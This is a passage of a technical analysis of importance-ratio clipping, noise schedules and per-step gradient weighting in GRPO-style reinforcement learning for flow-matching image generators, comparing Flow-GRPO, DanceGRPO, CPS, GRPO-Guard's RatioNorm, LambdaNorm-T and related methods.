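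Differences between latents could explain all of the excess variance. Wang, Priye and colleagues show that pooling samples with different path variances adds a quarter of the variance of $\lambda/D$ to the total. To explain the whole gap, $\lambda/D$ would need a standard deviation of about 0.0013 across samples, or 23% of its average of 0.0054. That spread is modest, but the paper doesn't report the actual standard deviation.

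The audit also shows how averaging can hide a large policy change. Its reported effective sample size at the last step, calculated from averaged ratios, is 99.99993% of the actual number of samples, which suggests that the old samples are nearly as good as new ones. With $\lambda$ near 89, the formula for full ratios, $e^{-\lambda}$, gives a fraction of about $10^{-39}$. During a training run, the averaged ratio will therefore stay close to 1 long after exact reweighting has become impossible.

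In a second set of runs, Wang, Priye and colleagues standardized the averaged log-ratio with its predicted mean and variance and clipped the extremes. This removed almost all of the left shift at the last step, where $\lambda/D$ fell from 0.0054 to 0.0001 and the average log-ratio rose from −0.0027 to −0.00004. The reward barely changed, from −0.0081 to −0.0082. The miniature model has a quarter as many latent coordinates as Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 512 pixels, and the experiment measured compressibility rather than image quality, so the results don't show whether the shift harms images in a full-sized model.

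## How the ratio changes with noise level

Flow-GRPO applies one clip range to every denoising step, but the path variance λ can be many times larger at one step than at another. λ sets both the shift and the spread of the log-ratio, and how much it varies across steps depends mainly on the noise schedule.

### From a velocity change to a path variance

Suppose training changes the network's predicted velocity at some latent by $\Delta v = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$. In Flow-GRPO's denoising step, the velocity affects the mean in two ways: it sets the ordinary move toward the image, and it enters the estimate of the noise that the sampler removes. Together these give

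$$\Delta\mu = -\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)\Delta t\,\Delta v.$$

Dividing the squared length of this shift by the squared noise, $s^2 = \sigma_t^2\Delta t$, gives the path variance:

$$\lambda = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2 \frac{\Delta t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\Delta v\|^2.$$

Ping and colleagues give half of this expression as the KL divergence between the two policies. The last factor, $\|\Delta v\|^2$, measures how much the network's prediction has changed. The bracket is the extra movement of the mean from removing estimated noise. Dividing by $\sigma_t^2$ makes the same movement count for more when the step is less noisy. λ is proportional to $\Delta t$ because a longer step moves the mean in proportion to $\Delta t$ but increases the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$.

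Flow-GRPO uses the schedule $\sigma_t = \eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where η sets the overall noise level. Liu and colleagues got their best text-rendering results with η = 0.7. With this schedule, the bracket is $1+\eta^2/2$ at every step, and

$$\lambda = \frac{(1+\eta^2/2)^2}{\eta^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\Delta t\,\|\Delta v\|^2.$$

If two steps have equal length and equal velocity changes, but one starts at t = 0.9 and the other at t = 0.1, the factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at the noisy step and 9 at the clean one. This makes λ 81 times larger at t = 0.1, whatever the value of η. The log-ratio's mean is 81 times further below zero there, and its standard deviation is 9 times larger.

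DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma_t$ constant, so when the steps are equal, only the bracket can make λ change with t. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) gives the default value of σ as 0.3. At this value, the bracket is 1.005 at t = 0.9 and 1.405 at t = 0.1. λ scales with the square of the bracket, so it is only about twice as large at the low-noise step. The difference is this small because σ is small. With a constant σ of 0.7, λ would be almost 10 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

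The *λ-Controlled GRPO* paper has a minus sign where the bracket above has a plus. In Wang, Priye and colleagues' notation, time runs from the image to the noise, and their drift is correct for a random process running in that direction. The sampler runs from the noise to the image, so the sign should be plus. With Flow-GRPO's schedule and η = 0.7, the wrong sign would make λ about 2.7 times too small at every step but leave the 81-fold ratio unchanged. With a constant σ of 0.3, it would reverse the trend, making λ smaller at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. The measurements in the paper's audit don't depend on this formula.

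### Coefficients-preserving sampling

Wang and Yu proposed a third way of adding noise, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), because the samplers in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add more noise than they remove when the number of steps is small. For example, a Flow-GRPO step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 with η = 0.7 should leave noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, but it leaves about 0.415. The excess builds up, so the finished images that the reward model scores look grainy.

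CPS instead builds the next latent from the model's estimate of the image, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$, and its estimate of the noise, $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$. Writing $t' = t - \Delta t$ for the time at the end of the step,

$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\,\hat x_0 + t'\cos\!\left(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat x_1 + t'\sin\!\left(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\epsilon.$$

The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total noise level is always $t'$. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that noise is fresh. The noise added in the step is therefore $s = t'\sin(\eta\pi/2)$, which depends on where the step ends and does not contain the factor $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Rearranging the divergence that Ping and colleagues derive for CPS gives

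$$\sqrt{\lambda} = \left[\frac{\Delta t}{t'\sin(\eta\pi/2)} + (1-t)\tan\!\left(\frac{\eta\pi}{4}\right)\right]\|\Delta v\|.$$

The first term is the ordinary step measured in units of the noise, and it grows rapidly as the step's endpoint approaches the image. The second term comes from replacing estimated noise with fresh noise. It also grows as the endpoint nears the image, but it stays bounded.

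The following table shows how λ varies within each schedule for steps of length 0.05 with equal velocity changes. Each column is scaled so that λ is 1 at t = 0.9, so the table doesn't show which schedule has the larger λ.

| Start of step | Flow-GRPO | Constant σ = 0.3 | CPS, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t = 0.5 | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |
| t = 0.2 | 36 | 1.4 | 46 |
| t = 0.1 | 81 | 2.0 | 173 |

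The CPS column gives the true importance ratio, which CPS training does not use. At the last step $t'$ is zero, so the sampler adds no noise and computing the log-probability would require dividing by zero. Wang and Yu therefore drop the denominator $2s^2$ at every step.

Removing the denominator reverses the pattern. In the example above, the standard deviation of the true log-ratio is 13 times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9 with the denominator, but 22 times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1 without it. The left shift becomes nearly even, only 1.7 times larger at t = 0.9. If all steps share one clip range, clipping in CPS training should therefore begin at the noisy steps, the opposite of Flow-GRPO.

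Wang and Yu found that CPS training failed to converge when they kept the denominator. When they removed it from ordinary Flow-GRPO, the reward rose faster at first but ended about the same. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which uses CPS to train a latent diffusion model for reasoning, also reports that dividing by the noise overemphasizes the later, less random steps. Neither result isolates the effect of clipping, because the denominator also changes the size of each step's gradient.

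### Near the image, and on real timestep grids

Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, λ grows like 1/t as t approaches zero, unless the velocity changes also shrink. Wang, Priye and colleagues show that λ stays finite if the squared change in the drift falls at least in proportion to t, and grows without limit if that squared change stays above some positive value.

This problem remains when σ is constant. The noise stays the same size, but the correction to the mean includes a factor of 1/t, so λ grows like $1/t^2$ as t approaches 0. With σ = 0.3, λ for a step starting at t = 0.01 would be about 29 times its value at t = 0.9, compared with 891 times under Flow-GRPO's schedule.

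In practice, no step starts at t = 0. With ten equal steps, the last one starts at t = 0.1, so the timestep grid limits how large λ can get. Flow-GRPO's formula gives infinite noise at t = 1, so an implementation has to substitute a finite value for the first step, and λ at that step depends on the value chosen.

Real grids are often uneven, and GRPO-Guard (Wang et al.) lets the step length vary between steps. Stable Diffusion 3 models typically take short steps at high noise and longer ones at low noise. A simple example is the grid $t = 3u/(1+2u)$, with u falling from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps. The step at u = 0.9 starts at t = 0.964 and has length 0.041, while the step at u = 0.1 starts at t = 0.25 and has length 0.25.

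This mapping divides $(1-t)/t$ by 3 everywhere, so the factor of 81 between those two steps does not change. But the later step becomes about 6 times longer, which raises the ratio of their path variances to about 490. With a constant σ of 0.3, that ratio rises to about 8, mostly because of the difference in step length. DanceGRPO's schedule therefore makes λ nearly even across steps only if the steps are nearly equal in length.

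The variation also depends on which steps are used for training. Ping and colleagues added noise at only three steps per image, chosen at random from the first half of the trajectory. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's schedule, the path variances at t = 0.9 and t = 0.6 differ by a factor of 6, so restricting training to the first half removes most of the variation. Xue and colleagues also trained on a random subset of steps, but drew it from the whole trajectory, including the low-noise steps.

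All these comparisons assume that the velocity changes by the same amount at every step. In real training it may not, because the network uses the same weights at every t and low-noise steps have larger gradients under Flow-GRPO.

### What GRPO-Guard measured

Wang and colleagues plotted histograms of the ratio at different denoising steps during Flow-GRPO training. The model was almost certainly Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the only model for which they report Flow-GRPO results. At low-noise steps, the histograms were wider and centered further below 1.

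Both changes are in the direction the formula predicts. Under the formula, the center should also move faster than the width grows, because the shift is proportional to λ and the spread to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The plots are not enough to test the factor of 81. That test would require the mean and variance at each step, along with the timestep grid. Pooling different latents also widens each histogram.

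They also recorded how often the ratio crossed each clipping bound. At step 8, the last in their plot, many ratios fell below the lower bound. None did at earlier steps, and none crossed the upper bound at any step. If the sampler took Flow-GRPO's usual ten steps, training left out at least one later step with even less noise.

A smoothly varying λ can produce clipping at only one step because the share of ratios below the lower bound rises steeply once λ gets large enough. In the earlier example with 65,536 coordinates, half of all ratios are below the bound when λ is about 13. Suppose λ reaches that value at the last trained step, which starts at t = 0.2, and that the steps have equal lengths and equal velocity changes. The formula then gives 16% of ratios below the bound at the step before it and 3% at the one before that. On the uneven grid above, the shares are 6% and 0.1%.

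The measured concentration therefore roughly matches the theoretical prediction for an uneven grid and is somewhat sharper than the prediction for an even one. The absence of upper crossings is consistent with the earlier calculation for the averaged ratio.

The plot from Wang and colleagues shows no ratios above 1 + ε. This contradicts their claim that gradients from such ratios escape clipping at all steps, which they connect to the damage they see throughout the denoising process. Clipping was inactive for both positive-advantage and negative-advantage samples at every trained step before the last. At the last step, some negative-advantage samples were clipped, but no positive-advantage ones were. This imbalance could therefore explain worse images only through its effect at that step, whereas clipping that is too loose could contribute at every step.

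These step-by-step measurements and the audit of the miniature model both use Flow-GRPO's schedule. The audit's published figures cover the last of eight steps. The predictions for a constant σ and for CPS come from formulas. Wang and colleagues trained DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, but their histograms and clip fractions are for Flow-GRPO. Similar plots for DanceGRPO would help test the formula, which predicts much less variation between steps than for Flow-GRPO.

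Even with Flow-GRPO, clipping may not always be confined to the last step. In runs on FLUX.1-dev, Wang, Priye and colleagues recorded overall clip fractions of 96% to 99%, depending on the reward. They don't break these down by step, but fractions this high would require clipping at nearly every step. The rounding discrepancies that affect FLUX in bf16 could cause some of this clipping. Measuring the ratios before the first update on a batch would show how much.

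## Normalizing the ratio

Wang and colleagues use a single clip range for all denoising steps and correct the ratio itself, a method they call RatioNorm. They considered giving each step its own range but decided that tuning so many ranges for each model and task would take too many experiments.

### Centering and rescaling

RatioNorm cancels the log-ratio's negative mean and multiplies the result by the step's noise:

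$$\log \hat r = s\left(\log r + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}\right) = \epsilon\cdot\Delta\mu.$$

The added term is $\lambda/2$, so the bracket contains only the random part of the log-ratio, $\sqrt{\lambda}\,z$, which is symmetric around zero. Since $\sqrt{\lambda} = \|\Delta\mu\|/s$, multiplying by $s$ cancels the noise level and leaves $\|\Delta\mu\|\,z$, the raw shift of the mean times the sampler's noise.

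Centering alone, which adds $\lambda/2$ back, would balance the two clipping bounds even if Flow-GRPO kept its clip range of 0.0001. In the earlier example with 65,536 coordinates, at $\lambda = 13$, the share of samples above the upper bound would rise from 0.015% to 3.5%, and the share below the lower bound would fall from 50% to 3.5%. Most of the change comes from samples with negative advantages that are no longer clipped, so balancing the bounds can also loosen the clipping overall. Wang and colleagues tested centering alone in an ablation, but they give clip ranges only for the baselines and the complete method.

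For the averaged ratio, verl-omni's documentation of the method of Wang and colleagues gives the matching form:

$$\log \hat r_{\text{avg}} = s\left(\log \bar r + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2Ds^2}\right) = \frac{\epsilon\cdot\Delta\mu}{D}.$$

The added term cancels a term of equal size already in the log-ratio, and nothing in the result penalizes a large shift in the mean. The documentation is therefore misleading when it describes the added term as a penalty on drift in the mean.

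### A limit on raw displacement

Wang and colleagues say that RatioNorm standardizes the log-ratio, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Here that would leave only $z$, a standard normal variable with no information about how far the policy has moved. RatioNorm multiplies by $s$ instead of dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the spread still depends on the size of the shift. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately to preserve the sign and relative magnitude of $\Delta\mu$.

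The averaged, normalized log-ratio has a standard deviation of $\|\Delta\mu\|/D$. Clipping now limits the raw displacement of the mean, whereas the original log-ratio measured displacement in units of the step's noise.

With GRPO-Guard's usual clip range of 0.000002 and 65,536 coordinates, the normalized ratio's standard deviation equals the clip range when $\|\Delta\mu\| = 0.000002 \times 65{,}536 = 0.131$. This is a typical shift of only 0.0005 per coordinate, in a latent whose coordinates start with a standard deviation of 1. 16% of samples then lie beyond each bound.

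The table compares this with the displacement at which 16% of samples have ratios below Flow-GRPO's lower bound, the only one of its bounds that has much effect. The values are for ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule with η = 0.7.

| Start of step | Noise s | Displacement, Flow-GRPO | Displacement, RatioNorm | λ at RatioNorm's displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
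| t = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| t = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3.2 |

RatioNorm reaches this level of clipping at a smaller displacement than Flow-GRPO does at every step, 14 times smaller at t = 0.9 and 1.6 times smaller at t = 0.1.

One argument for limiting raw displacement is that, with equal steps and Flow-GRPO's schedule, it equals the change in the network's velocity prediction times a factor that is the same at every step. RatioNorm therefore applies the same limit to changes in that prediction at all noise levels.

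Trust-region theory supports limiting total variation instead, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Ping and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in reward that falls as the largest total variation between the old and new policies at any step increases. For a Gaussian step, total variation depends only on displacement in noise units. At RatioNorm's displacement of 0.131, it is 8% at t = 0.9 and 63% at t = 0.1. At the Flow-GRPO displacements in the table, it is about 83% at every step. By this measure, RatioNorm is stricter than Flow-GRPO at every step, but much less so at the low-noise steps.

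RatioNorm doesn't fully equalize the log-ratio's spread on an uneven timestep grid either. On the previous section's example grid, equal velocity changes make the spread of Flow-GRPO's log-ratio 22 times larger at the low-noise step than at the high-noise step. RatioNorm reduces this to a factor of 6, which remains because the steps differ in length.

DanceGRPO keeps the noise level σ constant. If the steps are equal, multiplying by $s$ scales every log-ratio by the same number, which only rescales the clip range, so only centering helps. If the steps are unequal, rescaling can be harmful. On the same uneven grid, with σ = 0.3, it increases the difference in spread from a factor of about 3 to about 7.

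The appropriate clip range also depends on image size. At a fixed clip range, the shift per coordinate that RatioNorm allows is proportional to $\sqrt{D}$, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the allowed shift.

### Clip ranges after normalization

The baselines in *GRPO-Guard* use a clip range of 0.0001, and the complete method uses 0.000002. The second range is 50 times smaller, but RatioNorm also shrinks the log-ratio by a factor of $s$, so the clip is effectively about 33 times tighter at t = 0.9 and 4 times tighter at t = 0.1. Comparing GRPO-Guard with Flow-GRPO therefore tests centering and a much stricter clip together. A run with the ordinary ratio and a smaller clip range would help separate their effects.

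For training on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, Wang and colleagues used a clip range of 0.000004. They call this range "smaller", although it is twice as large. They chose it because PickScore training shows relatively little reward hacking. That would justify a looser limit, so they probably meant "larger" and gave the correct number. Their CVPR supplement repeats both the number and the word "smaller". The verl-omni documentation recommends 0.000002.

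The numerical differences between sampling and training programs described earlier can push samples outside such a narrow range. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. If the two programs' velocity predictions differed by that much in every coordinate, the apparent displacement in a step of length 0.1 would be about 0.12. Around 29% of samples would then fall outside RatioNorm's range before the first update.

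This could contribute to the high clip fractions that Wang, Priye and colleagues recorded on FLUX.1-dev. Depending on the reward, the fractions were 89% to 96% with RatioNorm, only slightly below the 96% to 99% without it.

In Wang and colleagues' own runs, RatioNorm evened out the clipping, with roughly equal shares of samples crossing the two bounds and similar shares across denoising steps. The balance between the bounds follows from the formula whenever the update is independent of the sample's noise, so it mainly confirms that the correction works as designed. The similarity across steps is more informative because the formula doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that training moved the mean by similar raw distances at each step.

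Ping and colleagues object that recentering leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because the ratio is still a noisy, single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved. Centering removes the part of the log-ratio that equals minus the KL divergence but keeps the noise, so the displacement affects only how widely the noise spreads. At a displacement of 0.131, about two thirds of the samples from one latent stay inside the clipping range and the rest fall outside, although the policy change is the same for all of them. At ten times that displacement, 8% are still inside.

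Even for very large policy changes, clipping with RatioNorm removes the gradients of only about half the samples, namely those with positive advantages and high ratios or negative advantages and low ratios. Clipping with Flow-GRPO's original ratio also removes the gradients of about half, but nearly all of those samples have negative advantages.

### LambdaNorm-T: standardizing the log-ratio

Wang, Priye and colleagues do standardize the log-ratio. Their method, LambdaNorm-T, adds $\lambda/(2D)$ to the averaged log-ratio and divides by the predicted standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda}/D$. This leaves $z$, which the method turns back into a ratio with a chosen amount of spread:

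$$\tilde r = \exp\left(\sqrt{\nu}\,z - \frac{\nu}{2}\right), \qquad \nu = \varepsilon^2.$$

The T stands for the target variance, $\nu$, and subtracting $\nu/2$ gives the ratio a mean of 1. This allows clip ranges of a familiar size again, and Wang, Priye and colleagues used 0.2 for text rendering and 0.1 for PickScore. Neither the number of coordinates nor the step's noise level affects the distribution of $\tilde r$, so in principle the same range works at any resolution and any step.

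The drawback is that the distribution doesn't depend on the policy change either. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, about 16% of samples lie above 1.2 and 16% below 0.8, whether $\lambda$ is 0.0001 or 100. Clipping no longer limits how far the policy can drift, because it drops a fixed share of samples, set by $\nu$, and the sampler's noise determines which ones. The paper's proposed sensitivity tests vary $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.09, which at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would put between about 5% and 50% of samples outside the range.

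The method does respond to drift in other ways. It reduces the loss at steps where $\lambda$ exceeds a budget. Standardization also divides each unclipped sample's gradient by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, because Wang, Priye and colleagues treat the predicted mean and standard deviation as constants during differentiation. The gradient therefore weakens as the policy moves away, which slows further drift but doesn't stop it.

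Centering also changes which samples clipping drops. At $\lambda = 13$, a sample's true ratio exceeds 1 only if $z$ is above 1.8, but with LambdaNorm-T and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its normalized ratio exceeds the upper bound once $z$ passes 1.01. About 77% of the samples above that bound have become less probable under the current policy. If their advantages are positive, ordinary PPO would let training raise their probability again, but LambdaNorm-T drops them.

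The clip fractions measured on FLUX.1-dev were 6% to 10%, well below the predicted 31%. One possible reason is a small constant that the method adds to the predicted variance to avoid dividing by zero. With 65,536 coordinates and $\lambda = 13$, the predicted variance is only $3\times10^{-9}$. A constant of $10^{-8}$, a common choice in machine-learning code, would be three times as large and would cut the share of ratios outside the clip range to about 4% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Clipping would then still depend on the size of the policy change until $\lambda$ was well above 43, so the choice of constant could determine whether clipping limits drift at all.

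### Is RatioNorm merely empirical?

Wang, Priye and colleagues present LambdaNorm-T as an analytic replacement for GRPO-Guard's empirical correction. They write that this correction "is not derived from the transition kernel" (the Gaussian distribution of a denoising step) and that it recenters measured ratios after instability appears.

*GRPO-Guard* centers the ratio in the same way as LambdaNorm-T, starting from the same Gaussian density and deriving the same mean. RatioNorm calculates its correction from the two policies' means and the known noise level, so it doesn't need a batch average of observed ratios. In averaged form, this correction equals the $\lambda/(2D)$ that LambdaNorm-T adds. Neither method predicts the shift before an update, because both need the current policy's mean, which is available only after the parameters have changed.

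The criticism is fairer for the rescaling. Multiplying by $s$ removes the noise level from the formula, but *GRPO-Guard* does not derive that choice from a trust-region argument, and the clip range must be chosen separately. LambdaNorm-T derives its scale from the predicted variance, but has the drawback of making the clipped share constant.

The word "empirical" in Wang, Priye and colleagues' description of RatioNorm suggests that their code used batch statistics. If it did, the baseline they compared with LambdaNorm-T was not GRPO-Guard's method.

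### One ratio for a whole trajectory

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, use centering without rescaling. TMPO (Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization) trains a model to give trajectories relative probabilities that match their rewards, rather than simply maximizing reward. For each prompt, it generates 27 images from a branching tree that adds random noise at only three points. Each image gets a single ratio, whose logarithm is a sum over those points:

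$$\log \hat w = \sum_k\left(\log r_k + \frac{\|\Delta\mu_k\|^2}{2s_k^2}\right) = \sum_k \frac{\epsilon_k\cdot\Delta\mu_k}{s_k}.$$

Li and colleagues omit the multiplication by $s$ and sum over the steps instead of averaging, both to preserve the size of the gradient. Displacement therefore stays in noise units, and the variance of the full log-ratio is the sum of the three path variances. The step with the largest $\lambda$ contributes most to that variance. Because all three steps share one ratio, a large change at one step can make clipping drop the gradients of all three.

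The clip range of 0.2 looks wrong for this ratio. Li and colleagues average log-probabilities over the $D$ latent coordinates, which divides the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities by $D$ as well. This contradicts their argument that the factor of $1/D$ cancels because both policies share it. Suppose the path variance $\lambda$ is 13 at each of the three steps and the latent has 65,536 coordinates. The averaged log-ratio then has a standard deviation of about 0.0001, far below its upper clipping bound of 0.18, so clipping would never take effect. With the full log-ratio, about 97% of samples would fall outside the range. A range of 0.2 would suit the full ratio only if the three path variances added up to about 0.04.

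*What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, warns of both failures. A clip range meant for single tokens has no effect on a length-averaged ratio, while a whole response's unaveraged ratio almost always falls outside the range, so the gradient vanishes. Li and colleagues also used a clip range of 0.2 for their baselines, including Flow-GRPO. If those baselines averaged over coordinates, as Flow-GRPO's code does, they effectively ran without clipping.

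### What the ratio loses as an importance weight

The ratio also multiplies the advantage, so changing it to improve clipping changes how much each sample counts. Centering multiplies the full ratio by $e^{\lambda/2}$, which raises its mean from 1 to 1.02 at $\lambda = 0.04$, 1.65 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 700 at $\lambda = 13$. Li and colleagues acknowledge giving up an unbiased ratio to get a symmetric log-ratio.

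For one step from a given latent, the extra factor is the same for every sample, so the samples' relative weights remain correct. But latents where the policy has moved further get too much weight relative to other latents. RatioNorm also distorts the relative weights within a latent, because multiplying the log-ratio by $s$ raises the centered ratio to the power $s$.

In practice, RatioNorm has little left to lose, because averaging over coordinates had already removed nearly all of the reweighting.

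LambdaNorm-T restores the ratio's mean of 1, but the resulting ratio is the exact importance weight for a hypothetical policy, whose mean has moved by $\varepsilon$ noise units in the same direction as the real policy's mean. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weights correct for a move of 0.2 noise units even if the real mean moved by 0.01 or 10.

Weighting the samples with one quantity and limiting the update with another would avoid this conflict. Ping and colleagues' theory weights samples by the unmodified ratio and limits the policy change with a separate constraint, but the full ratio becomes too noisy to use as a weight once $\lambda$ is large. *OP-GRPO* (2026) makes a similar separation. It also trains on samples from policies other than the current batch's old policy, so it multiplies the loss by a weight for the whole trajectory to correct for the different source, and it keeps the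 ordinary per-step ratio for clipping. Merging the two would cancel the old policy from the formula. Clipping would then depend on the distance from whichever policy generated the sample, and it would drop many more samples.

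## Reweighting gradients across denoising steps

Clipping, which determines whether a sample contributes to an update, is a separate problem from gradient size, which determines how much it contributes. In the first update on a batch, clipping removes nothing, yet with ten equal steps Flow-GRPO's gradient is about nine times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. A step can therefore dominate training even if its ratios never leave the clip range. Reweighting a step's loss doesn't fix clipping either, because it doesn't change the step's ratios, and a clipped sample's gradient is still zero after reweighting.

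### The gradient's scale at each stage

An unclipped sample contributes the gradient of its log-ratio, multiplied by its advantage and by the ratio, which is so close to 1 that it hardly matters. The log-ratio depends on the network through the step's mean, and the mean depends on the predicted velocity:

$$\nabla_{\mu}\log r = \frac{\epsilon}{s} - \frac{\Delta\mu}{s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial v_\theta} = -\beta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \beta_t = 1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}.$$

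Multiplying them and substituting $s = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ gives

$$\nabla_{v}\log r = -\beta_t\left(\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon - \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule keeps $\beta_t$ the same at every step, so the noise term grows as $\sigma_t$ shrinks. This gives low-noise steps large gradients.

Correcting the log-ratio's mean adds $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/(2s^2)$, whose gradient cancels the $\Delta\mu$ term and leaves a scale of $\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$. This barely changes the gradient's size, because the canceled term is only $\sqrt{\lambda/D}$ times as long as the noise term, or 1.4% at $\lambda = 13$ with 65,536 coordinates. RatioNorm also multiplies the log-ratio by $s$, which changes the scale to $\Delta t$. Wang and colleagues then multiply the loss by $1/\Delta t$, which makes the scale constant across steps.

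The table gives the low-noise gradient relative to the high-noise gradient, for equal steps and for the uneven grid from the section on noise levels.

| Method | Scale | Equal steps, t = 0.1 against 0.9 | Uneven grid, t = 0.25 against 0.964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, with or without mean correction | √Δt/σ | 9 | 22 |
| RatioNorm | Δt | 1 | 6 |
| RatioNorm with the factor 1/Δt | Constant | 1 | 1 |

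In training, Wang and colleagues found that gradient magnitudes varied about 20-fold across steps in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold in GRPO-Guard. The predicted difference with the uneven grid is 22-fold for Flow-GRPO, or 12-fold if training leaves out the last step. The uneven grid is probably close to the one Flow-GRPO actually uses. In *PCPO*, which presents a rival weighting method, Lee and Ye (2025) calculate that the sum of $\beta_t\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ over Flow-GRPO's ten steps is 4.315. The uneven grid gives about 4.3, while equal steps would give about 6.4.

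The scale factor is now constant, so the remaining 2.5-fold variation must have another source. The full gradient also depends on how strongly the network's parameters affect its velocity at each noise level, and no fixed formula in $\sigma_t$ and $\Delta t$ removes that dependence.

DanceGRPO needs a different factor because its $\sigma$ is constant and $\beta_t$ varies. After RatioNorm the gradient scale is $\beta_t\,\Delta t$, so the factor that cancels it is $1/(\beta_t\,\Delta t)$. *GRPO-Guard* gives the factor as $\beta_t/\Delta t$, which leaves a scale of $\beta_t^2$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, that makes the gradient about twice as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. Using $1/\Delta t$ alone would leave a 1.4-fold difference. The published factor may be only a misprint.

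### Weighting by noise or by step length

In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) weight each step's loss by its noise, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and normalize the weights to average 1. They wanted training to concentrate on early steps, where random noise changes the result most. To measure the effect of noise, they added it at one step of an otherwise deterministic trajectory and recorded the spread in PickScore, using 200 prompts and 24 images per prompt. The spread was largest in the first few steps and close to zero near the end.

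Their weight gives the velocity gradient a scale of $\beta_t\,\Delta t$, the same as RatioNorm does. But the ratio is unchanged, so all the clipping problems remain. The rule also favors early steps less than its description suggests. With equal steps, it only evens out the scale, as He and colleagues note. On the uneven grid, the last step still gets six times the scale of the early one.

The weighting did help on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colors and positions. After 1,200 training steps, it raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92.

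Lee and Ye consider the original scale an accident of the sampler's mathematics. They think each step's credit should be proportional to its length, meaning how much of the path from noise to image it covers. They therefore replace the original scale with $\zeta\,\Delta t$, choosing $\zeta$ so that the total over all steps stays the same.

They also appeal to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, but the analogy doesn't support their conclusion. When the reward comes only at the end, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each action's full log-probability by the same advantage. That gradient includes the original scale, so applying REINFORCE literally gives the unweighted update.

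With PCPO, which reweights gradients across denoising steps, DanceGRPO trained FLUX to a score of 0.36 on HPSv2.1, a learned model of human preferences, in 148 epochs instead of 209. PCPO also replaces the ratio with its logarithm in the loss, so reweighting may not account for the whole gain. But when Lee and Ye added PCPO's components to DDPO one at a time, reweighting sped up training the most.

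For Flow-GRPO, PCPO and TempFlow-GRPO prescribe the same relative weights. Lee and Ye argue that the two methods differ for DanceGRPO, where the original scale already favors short, noisy steps relative to their length. They tested a schedule that favored those steps even more, and it did worse than no reweighting. But that schedule did not use TempFlow-GRPO's formula, which gives $\beta_t\,\Delta t$ when σ is constant, close to what Lee and Ye recommend.

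### Damping only the steps that exceed a budget

Wang, Priye and colleagues never amplify a step. In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, a step's loss keeps its full weight until the path variance per coordinate, averaged over the batch, exceeds a budget $\tau$:

$$w = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\lambda/D + \varepsilon_\lambda}}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{-\log q}{K}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $K$ is the number of late steps that share the path-variance budget, and $q$ is the fraction of the effective sample size to keep across those steps. The formula for $\tau$ follows from the earlier result that a step with path variance $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\lambda}$ of the effective sample size. Keeping 95% over five steps allows a total path variance of $-\log 0.95 = 0.0513$, or $\tau = 0.0103$ per step. A step with path variance 0.04 would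 then get a weight of about 0.51, and a step with path variance 0.005 would keep its full weight.

The 95% is only nominal, because the result uses the full $\lambda$ while the method compares the budget with $\lambda/D$. With 65,536 coordinates, a step at the budget has a full path variance of 672, so reweighting with full ratios would retain essentially none of the effective sample size. This variance is about 50 times the level at which Flow-GRPO's lower bound excludes half of all samples.

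Path variance in the text-rendering run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 stayed far below this budget. Wang, Priye and colleagues report an average of 0.000332 over the late steps. Even if one step accounted for all the variance, it would reach only 0.0017, so every late step kept its full weight and damping can't explain that run's results. Damping probably did act in the PickScore run, which had a budget of 0.002 and stayed near it. With RatioNorm and no budget, late-step path variance rose to 3.4 times that level by step 80.

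Damping also has no effect on the first update of a batch, when $\lambda$ is zero at every step and the gradients are already unequal. An appendix to the paper proposes an optional weight proportional to $s$, similar to TempFlow-GRPO's, to address this imbalance, but the main method does not include it.

### Are equal gradients the right target?

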